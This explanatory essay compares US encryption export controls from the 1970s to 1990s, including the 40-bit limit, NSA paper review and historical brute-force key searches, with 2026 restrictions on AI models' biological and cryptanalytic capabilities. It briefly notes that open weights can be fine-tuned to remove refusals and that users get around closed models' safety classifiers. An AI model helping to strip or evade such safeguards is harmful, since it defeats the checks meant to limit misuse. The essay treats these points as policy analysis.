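# Restricting Dual-Use AI Capabilities: Lessons from the Encryption Export Controls

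## Encryption, AI models and export law: what is being compared

A dual-use technology has both legitimate and harmful uses. Encryption is one example, since the same software protects bank transfers and terrorists' messages equally well. Until 2000 the United States treated strong encryption almost as a weapon, and companies generally needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help somebody make a virus more dangerous, and both governments and AI developers now restrict what certain models will do and who can use them. The encryption controls are a finished case to compare with these newer restrictions, because the US government tried for years to limit the spread of a kind of software and then largely gave up.

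### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles data mathematically so that only someone with the right key, a string of zeros and ones, can recover the original. If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper can only try one key after another, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compared this to a burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism of a safe's combination lock and has to keep dialing until the door opens.

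Key length, the number of bits in the key, therefore determines how much computing the attack takes. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and on average an attacker finds it after trying half of them. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, times as many keys to search. Blaze and colleagues calculated that, at 1995 prices, an attacker could buy 25 programmable chips for $10,000, each able to test 30 million keys a second. Together, the chips would find a 40-bit key in about 12 minutes and a 56-bit key in about a year and a half.

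For the person encrypting, though, a 128-bit key takes little more computing than a 40-bit one, as Blaze and colleagues pointed out. When they wrote, US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Such a cap saves honest users almost no computing and makes their data easier for attackers to read. Data encrypted under a fixed cap also becomes less secure every year. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, an attacker with the same budget can break keys roughly 14 bits longer after 20 years.

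Encryption mostly reaches people as software, and export lawyers distinguish between its source code and its object code. Source code is the program as a programmer writes it, in statements that other people can read. A compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Most application software comes to its users as object code, as the University of Washington explains in *Source Code and Object Code*. A cryptographer can learn how a cipher works by reading its source code, and can also compile the same text into a working product within minutes. Source code is therefore both an explanation and a tool, and much of the later litigation concerned this dual role.

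### Licenses, exports and publication

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on its Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item, program or piece of technical information to a foreign country or person. Most things under the EAR need no license for most destinations. Whether one is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

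Commercial encryption was on the Munitions List until the end of 1996. President Bill Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) set the terms for moving it to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, carried out the move that December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Encryption designed specifically for military use stayed with the State Department.

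Encryption was still treated differently from ordinary commercial products after the change of department. Under Clinton's order, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Justice could all review any license application, and Justice gained a vote on the senior boards. Clinton also directed Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", meaning what it does when it runs, regardless of what it might teach a reader. He also exempted encryption controls from the legal provisions on foreign availability, meaning the existence of a comparable product outside the controlling country's reach. Commerce could still consider foreign competition in licensing decisions, but it had no duty to act on it.

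BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines "export" broadly. The term includes electronic transmission abroad and the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law counts that as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, as BIS explains in *Deemed exports*, and it does not cover object code. Encryption software has a separate, broader definition of export, which includes putting a controlled program on a website that people abroad can reach, unless whoever posts it takes precautions against unauthorized downloads.

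Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company, without writing a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to BIS guidance for exporters (2024), the letter names the items or activities that now need a license and the policy for reviewing applications. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR. The government does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

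For software, the most important limit on export controls is the published exclusion. Information and software already available to the public, with no restriction on passing them further, generally fall outside the EAR. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a copy in an open library or a posting on a public website is enough. Commerce has made two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if they are ready to run on a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same text on a disk is, unless it meets the conditions for encryption source code. The exclusion is therefore a policy that regulators have narrowed before and might try to narrow again for AI, though whether the courts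 would let them is a separate question.

### AI models, weights and access

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers in the function, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. A model often has billions of weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and train it further to change its behavior, for instance so that it no longer refuses certain requests.

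A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, and people use it by sending requests over the internet. The developer therefore keeps a good deal of control after release. It can run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. It can offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. It can also close an account or withdraw the model entirely. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot see what people ask their copies or recall the files. A restriction therefore lasts only if it is part of the weights. One way to attempt this is data exclusion, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

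Weights do not fit neatly into the legal categories developed for encryption. Like object code, they cannot be read as a set of instructions, but people who download them routinely modify them, much as programmers modify source code. Commerce first tried to control them in January 2025, by requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced models. The rule did not cover open-weight models, because published technology is outside the EAR, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *The Parting Blow*. That May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to repeal it.

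Export law is also difficult to apply to remote use. When someone in Toronto queries a closed model in Virginia, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay in Virginia. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce departed from that position in June 2026, when it used an "is informed" letter to require a license for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described this step as novel.

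Two kinds of AI model matter for biology. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from human language. They can explain a published method or suggest why an experiment failed, and the fear is that they will help someone who could not otherwise have done the work. Biological models learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. They may predict a mutation's effects or propose a new protein with a desired property. A novice would get little from this, but an expert might use it to design something that does not exist in nature. Academic groups build many of these biological models and often publish the weights, whereas developers of the most capable language models keep theirs private.

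### What the controls are for

The encryption controls protected intelligence collection. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, and it may be unable to read a well-encrypted message. Clinton described the reason more generally as harm to national security and foreign policy, and held that the government could not argue about the availability of encryption products abroad, in public or in court, without touching on classified information. The agency loses access gradually, as each foreign ministry, bank or criminal group adopts strong encryption. A control that only slowed ordinary adoption, or left weak settings in common products, could therefore still be useful to the agency even if anyone determined enough could get around it.

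Restrictions on biological capabilities are meant to prevent a much rarer event, in which a person or group uses a model's help to make a biological weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with other tools, such as textbooks and search engines. A control that works on most people is less reassuring here, because a single determined group that gets around it could kill a great many. But the attacker's task is also harder. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program had everything needed to use it, while someone trying to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill that downloading a model does not provide.

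### The comparison in 2018

The analogy between AI and encryption predates today's models. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked for lessons in earlier dual-use technologies, including chemicals, biological engineering and cryptography. They thought AI resembled cryptography in several ways. Both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, with no physical object to stop at a border. Both have a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. The researchers concluded that governments might, by default, control AI much as they had controlled cryptography.

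They did not recommend it. "This may well be a path we should avoid," they wrote, citing the trouble governments had had in controlling cryptographic algorithms and network security tools through measures such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries to coordinate their export controls. They also doubted that limiting the spread of AI code could fully succeed by itself, because compliance would be imperfect and a well-funded adversary could steal the code, but they thought a mix of other measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

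The resemblance was closer in 2018 than it is now, at least for the leading systems. AI researchers then published much of their work openly, including source code, and an algorithm in a paper is much like a cipher in a paper. The strongest models of 2026 are weights that few organizations can afford to train and that their developers mostly keep on their own servers. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this arrangement, which they called "central access licensing", as an alternative to publication. A provider could limit the speed of use to make large-scale abuse harder and could forbid malicious uses in its terms. They also saw drawbacks: well-intentioned researchers would lose access to the underlying technology, an outsider might reconstruct a model by querying it many times, and a few organizations would hold a great deal of power. They left open, among other questions, how well a provider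 can tell malicious use from ordinary use and whether people without access could develop the technology themselves.

### Four questions

Those two open matters are also the points on which export controls on encryption came under most strain. With the cost to users and the response of the courts added, they give four questions to put to each case, from the controls of the 1990s to the current limits on biology:

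- Could anyone enforce the rule? For encryption, this means asking whether officials could detect and stop the copying of a program. For a closed model it means asking how often the developer's safeguards catch a dangerous request, and how often users get around them.
- Did foreign supply defeat it? A product made abroad matters only if it is comparable and if the people whom the rule is meant to stop can actually get it. The timing counts as well, since a control that buys two years may be worth having if someone uses the two years.
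- What did it cost legitimate users? Costs include lost sales and weaker security, but also research that scientists delay or abandon because a model refuses to help or a license takes too long.
- Did it survive legal challenge? In the United States a challenger can argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it used, or that the rule violates the First Amendment. The second argument is strongest against a prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before speaking or publishing, which US courts view with great suspicion. A company that restricts its own model on its own initiative faces neither objection, because both apply only to the government.

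## Government review of research papers before publication

Export rules exclude published information, so a government that wants to use them to keep a method secret has to act before the paper appears. US officials tried this with academic cryptography from the late 1970s, with two bird-flu papers in 2011 and, according to press reports, with AI companies' research on code-breaking in 2026. The research was unclassified in each case, and no law clearly allowed officials to stop publication, so they mostly relied on requests.

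### Cryptography papers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, the most advanced cryptography in the United States was classified and largely controlled by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then academics began to publish. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. The NSA acknowledged that they had worked without access to classified material but still regarded the technique as classified.

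In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional society of electrical engineers, warning that papers on cryptography might break the arms export rules. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with several more on the subject. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied any attempt to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the National Academies.

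Hellman took the letter to Stanford's general counsel. He recalled in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that the lawyer thought applying the arms rules to cryptography research would violate the First Amendment, but warned that only a court could settle the matter. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them if the government prosecuted.

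The government's one real legal power was over patents. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. The power applied only to people who sought patents, not to researchers who simply submitted papers to journals.

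Inman then argued the agency's case in public, which was unusual for an NSA director. In 1979 he warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications and protect its own. That July, *Cryptologia* published his article *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector* (1979). According to Wallerstein, the agency feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, discover that their existing ones were weak, or learn something that helped them against American codes. Code machines also stay in use for decades. Some American equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last through 2030.

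The NSA also had some influence over research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work, had agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher, arguing that publishing the probable results would harm national security. He suggested that both apply to the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment.

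In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because its members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance. They recommended instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the committee's conclusion.

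Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 researchers had submitted about 46 papers for review. The NSA saw a national security problem in two of them, and in both cases, Wallerstein reported, the agency and the authors reached a solution that satisfied everyone. In 1996 the National Research Council found the procedure still in effect. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the council saw no lasting chill on academic research.

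So the review burdened researchers very little. It is harder to say whether it protected much, since public-key cryptography was public before the review began. The field was also unusually easy to review. According to Wallerstein, it had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the work as well as they did.

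### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. That year, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described altered versions of the virus that could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

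The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give those details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year.

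Public-health laboratories watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses wanted the details that the board wanted to remove, and many of those laboratories were in Asia. Details withheld from the journals would not have counted as published, so sending them abroad might have required an export license. Officials never found a workable way to share them selectively. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more about the risks and benefits, the board reversed itself and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

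The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because European Union rules on dual-use exports cover technology for producing certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. The original manuscript had already been in the United States for months. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a license, then applied under protest, and the government granted one in April 2012.

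Erasmus went to court, arguing that the paper had never needed an export license because EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a court in Haarlem disagreed. It read the exemptions narrowly, because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons, and held that the work had a practical aim and went beyond what others had published. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific manuscript needs an export license. The Dutch government did not have to win the legal argument to enforce its demand, because a scientist with a laboratory, an employer and a paper due in *Science* could hardly ignore it.

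### An AI-discovered attack: HAWK

The 2026 dispute concerns attacks on ciphers. One attack that Anthropic did publish, on the digital signature scheme HAWK, shows what AI models can now find. Browsers use such schemes to check that they have reached the genuine website. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI developed HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team designed it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the attack.

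HAWK relied on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether one could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found one. The model worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

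Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28, after showing it to the US government and to other companies. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publication put no one's data at risk and eliminated a weak candidate before anyone depended on it. Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do when a model breaks something that people already use.

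### The NSA's request to AI companies

A milder version of that case had arisen by the autumn. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies had told the NSA they were progressing much faster than expected and, with enough computing power, might plausibly break some encryption.

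Two days before the statement, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters then reported that Google had also paused, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

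The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). That is difficult to reconcile with Reuters' account that leading American companies' work on the subject was at a virtual standstill.

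Reuters' sources also described rules the agency was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. The last rule resembles the compulsory review the study group rejected in 1981. The clearance requirement would go further by restricting who may do the research. One source said some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and be forbidden to see it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

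Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepted that researchers should carefully disclose attacks on working systems and give people time to prepare, but objected to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have attacked it for years and failed, and nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

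Whether she is right depends largely on how an adversary would get the results. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the American companies' work. A pause helps if theft is the main danger, because nobody can steal a result that hasn't been produced. If Chinese laboratories would find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause mostly delays defenders. One of Reuters' sources said the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, even on an accelerated schedule, so a 90-day lead would probably run out before they finished.

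Withholding the methods is easier to defend than pausing the research. A bank can replace a weak cipher without knowing how the attack on it works, whereas the flu laboratories of 2012 needed the details. On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without publishing any attack, though attackers could still infer from the warning that there was something to look for.

### Compliance without a statute

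Academic cryptographers cooperated after 1980 partly because the NSA asked for so little. They also had reason to fear harsher laws. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, predicted that a "tidal wave" of public outrage over lost technology would lead to laws stricter than the voluntary system. *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994), posted by the programmer John Gilmore, reproduces the newspaper story that reported his prediction. The flu researchers also depended on government grants and could expect stricter rules if they ignored the board.

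The AI companies have more money than any university, but the government can pressure them in other ways, such as the "is informed" letter Anthropic received in June. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. None of this proves that officials threatened anyone over cryptography. But a company whose next release may depend on the government's goodwill has good reason to agree to a request, and some executives also think the request is right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when".

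Requests for voluntary review work best on a few identifiable people who want to stay on good terms with the government. Even in 1982, the NSA worried that a radical breakthrough, which it called a "blockbuster" paper, might slip through. Researchers could decline to take part, and those who agreed sent their manuscripts to the agency and a journal at the same time, so other readers might have a copy before the NSA finished reading.

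Foreign researchers are further out of the government's reach. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The HAWK attack partly supports him, because an operator without specialist knowledge of lattices needed only a capable model, some guidance and about $100,000. American companies can make their own models refuse such work, though that would also deprive cipher designers of a good way to test their schemes. The companies cannot restrict a comparable model whose weights someone abroad has already published.

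## The 40-bit limit on exported encryption

The NSA could only ask academics to show it their papers, but companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed the government's permission. From 1992, the government almost automatically approved mass-market programs whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. Companies knew in advance what they could export, and officials could easily check whether a program complied. But the limit stayed at 40 bits for years while computers became much faster, and encryption that companies had weakened to meet it was still endangering people's data in 2016.

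### The 1992 agreement

The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached the agreement with the George H. W. Bush administration on July 17, 1992, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Until then, officials had judged mass-market encryption programs one at a time. A program that met the new conditions moved from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's civilian ones, and its maker usually needed no further approval to sell it abroad.

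The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the conditions. A program had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key, and it had to prevent users from changing the cipher or lengthening the key. The public-key encryption that two computers use to agree on a key had a separate limit of 512 bits. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same security because attackers have faster methods than trying every key. Normally only object code qualified, since a programmer could easily alter source code.

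To test a program, the State Department sent the company that made it a key and sample data, and the company sent back the encrypted result for comparison. Officials also controlled software that contained no encryption if it had an interface for adding it. Without that rule, a customer abroad could have bought the American program and added a strong cipher from elsewhere. The State Department published the 40-bit conditions in a newsletter rather than in the regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

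The council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Garfinkel's news report from the time, *NSA allows encryption*, quoted the computer security expert Eugene Spafford, who suspected that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or already knew how to break these ciphers.

Garfinkel also reported that a computer running 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS) could break a 40-bit RC4 key in a year. Avadis Tevanian of the computer maker NeXT said that a few hundred of his company's workstations could do it in a day. Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, expected the main threat to come from engineers using their employers' computers at night without permission. So the industry knew from the start that a large office network could defeat the encryption. 40-bit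 keys still protected people against attackers with only a few computers, at least for a while.

Customers abroad were limited to 40-bit encryption, with two exceptions. Products solely for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength, and officials generally let the foreign offices of American companies have stronger encryption for their own use.

### The export versions of Netscape and Lotus Notes

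Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s and designed SSL, the protocol that encrypted traffic between a browser and a website. The company sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States from April 1995 and offered customers elsewhere a version with 40-bit keys.

Many Americans used the weaker version too. Metzger (1995) wrote in *Re: SSL message broken* that Netscape could not offer the domestic version as a public download, so people had to buy it. He guessed, in a mailing-list argument, that 99 percent of the public had the export version. The figure is rough, but his reason is convincing, because most people will take a free download over a product they have to buy.

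The two versions also had to work together. A browser in Paris might connect to a server in Chicago, and the two would use the strongest cipher both supported. SSL therefore included weak "export" options alongside the strong ones, and servers everywhere accepted both.

By 1997 the domestic and export versions of the browser differed partly in where they were allowed to use strong encryption. That June, Netscape received approval to export 128-bit server software to certified banks. VeriSign, which issues the digital certificates that browsers use to recognize websites, would supply those banks with a special certificate that enabled strong encryption. According to *Netscape, 128-bit export* (1997), a copy of the announcement, customers abroad who already had the current browser did not need to download a new one. Their browsers must therefore have already contained 128-bit encryption but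 used it only with approved sites.

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, reached a different compromise for Notes, its program for business email and shared documents. The export version could use 64-bit keys if the NSA received 24 of the bits. Customers had lost confidence in 40-bit keys, and the Notes developer Ray Ozzie said the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution" (IEEE, *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government*, 1996).

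Charlie Kaufman, who worked on Notes, described the method in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (1996). Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each piece of data. The International Edition then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. The government could recover the 24 bits with its matching private key, and then had only 2^40 possible keys to search. Any other eavesdropper had to search 2^64, about 17 million times as many.

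A user who objected might have tried to delete the attachment. The recipient's copy of Notes therefore calculated what the attachment should contain and refused to decrypt the message if the attachment was missing or wrong. Kaufman acknowledged that software alone could not rule out tampering, but a user would have had to modify the program at both ends.

This was clearly better than a 40-bit key against most attackers, and no worse against the NSA. But it also created a new risk, because anyone who stole the government's private key would have needed to search only 40 bits to read a message from any International Edition. Customers abroad had to trust another country's intelligence agency to keep that key safe and use it properly.

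Lotus announced the arrangement in a January 1996 press release, but many users evidently missed it. Kaufman (1999) complained in *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased* that people periodically came across the old release and presented it as a revelation. One such episode caused trouble for Lotus in the Swedish press.

### How quickly 40 bits became too few

Blaze and colleagues assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which would halve the cost of breaking a 40-bit key just as often. The eight years from 1992 to 2000 contain five and a third doublings, so by 2000 the attack would cost about one fortieth as much. At that rate, an attack that cost $10,000 in 1992 would cost about 24 cents by 2015. To keep the cost constant, the government would have had to raise the limit by two bits every three years, to about 45 bits by 2000.

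The first well-known public attack on 40-bit export encryption came in 1995. On July 14, Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list for privacy-minded programmers, posted a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop and challenged others to decrypt it. He had placed the order under an invented name and address. Damien Doligez, a 27-year-old researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, searched for the key using 112 computers at INRIA and two universities. He found it in eight days, after trying just over half the possible keys.

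Doligez was modest about the result in *press conf*, a page of answers for journalists. He said the program had been easy to write, mostly by cutting and pasting existing code. Three programmers in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found the same key two hours before him. Some of his computers were old, and he thought 40 to 50 of the best personal computers then on sale would have been as fast.

Netscape replied that reading one message had taken about $10,000 worth of computing, and that the next would cost as much. Its *Official Response* (1995) concluded that the export version was strong enough for ordinary credit-card purchases and advised customers with more valuable secrets to use 128-bit encryption. Doligez agreed about credit cards but said he would not trust the export version with the password to a bank account. Netscape's advice was of little use to its customers outside the United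 States, who could not get the 128-bit version. Netscape pointed this out when it asked readers to help it lobby against the controls.

The $10,000 figure soon looked too high. The National Research Council reported that in January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated the attack in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. If such a machine lasts three years, eight days of its time cost about $600. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a programmable chip on a $400 card would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, for eight cents per key over the chip's lifetime.

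In January 1997 RSA Data Security published a series of encrypted messages and offered prizes for breaking them. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit one in three and a half hours, using about 250 idle workstations that together tried 100 billion keys an hour. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) reported that the decrypted message read "This is why you should use a longer key." He was somewhat lucky to find the key after trying only about a third of the possibilities. The cipher was also RC5, not the RC4 used in exported browsers, a point raised in the mailing-list discussion *Re: 40-bit RC5 crack meaningless??* (1997). Even so, a student had broken the longest key that most American software companies could freely export, using equipment that any large university had.

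The next limit was 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways of recovering users' keys. Officials maintained that breaking a single DES message would take months on a network of computers costing many millions of dollars. To disprove this, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that combined an ordinary personal computer with a large array of custom chips. In July 1998, the machine found a DES key in 56 hours.

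That search was also lucky, because it covered only a quarter of the possible keys. John Gilmore, who had led the machine's construction, wrote in *Re: DES Applicability Statement for Historic Status* (1998) that it could find any DES key in under ten days. A second machine would cost about as much as the first, or less if someone produced them in quantity. The EFF published the full design, but only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export controls.

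*Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey by Clayton at the University of Cambridge, gives the speed of each search, so the searches can be compared. The last column below shows how long each set of machines would have needed to try every 40-bit key.

| Search | Key it found | Equipment | Time taken | Keys tried per second | Time for all 40-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doligez, August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | 112 computers | 8 days | 850,000 | 15 days |
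| About 200 volunteers, August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Computers linked over the internet | 32 hours | 4.5 million | 2.8 days |
| Goldberg, January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | 28 million | 11 hours |
| EFF, July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 88.8 billion | 12 seconds |

The table exaggerates how quickly computers improved, since the later searches also used more machines or better-suited ones. The ciphers also differ: RC4 takes a relatively long time to prepare each new key, and the EFF's chips could only attack DES. Blaze and colleagues thought that such differences were equivalent to at most eight bits of key length. Even if a similar machine for RC4 were 256 times slower, the equivalent of all eight bits, it would try every 40-bit key in less than an hour.

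Blaze and colleagues had already recommended much longer keys in January 1996. They advised at least 45 bits to protect against a hacker with no budget who used idle computers, 60 bits against a corporate department with $300,000, and 75 bits against an intelligence agency. The 40-bit export limit was too low to protect against even the weakest attacker they considered. For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, they advised at least 90 bits. At its 1998 speed, the EFF's machine would need about 450 million years to try every 90-bit key.

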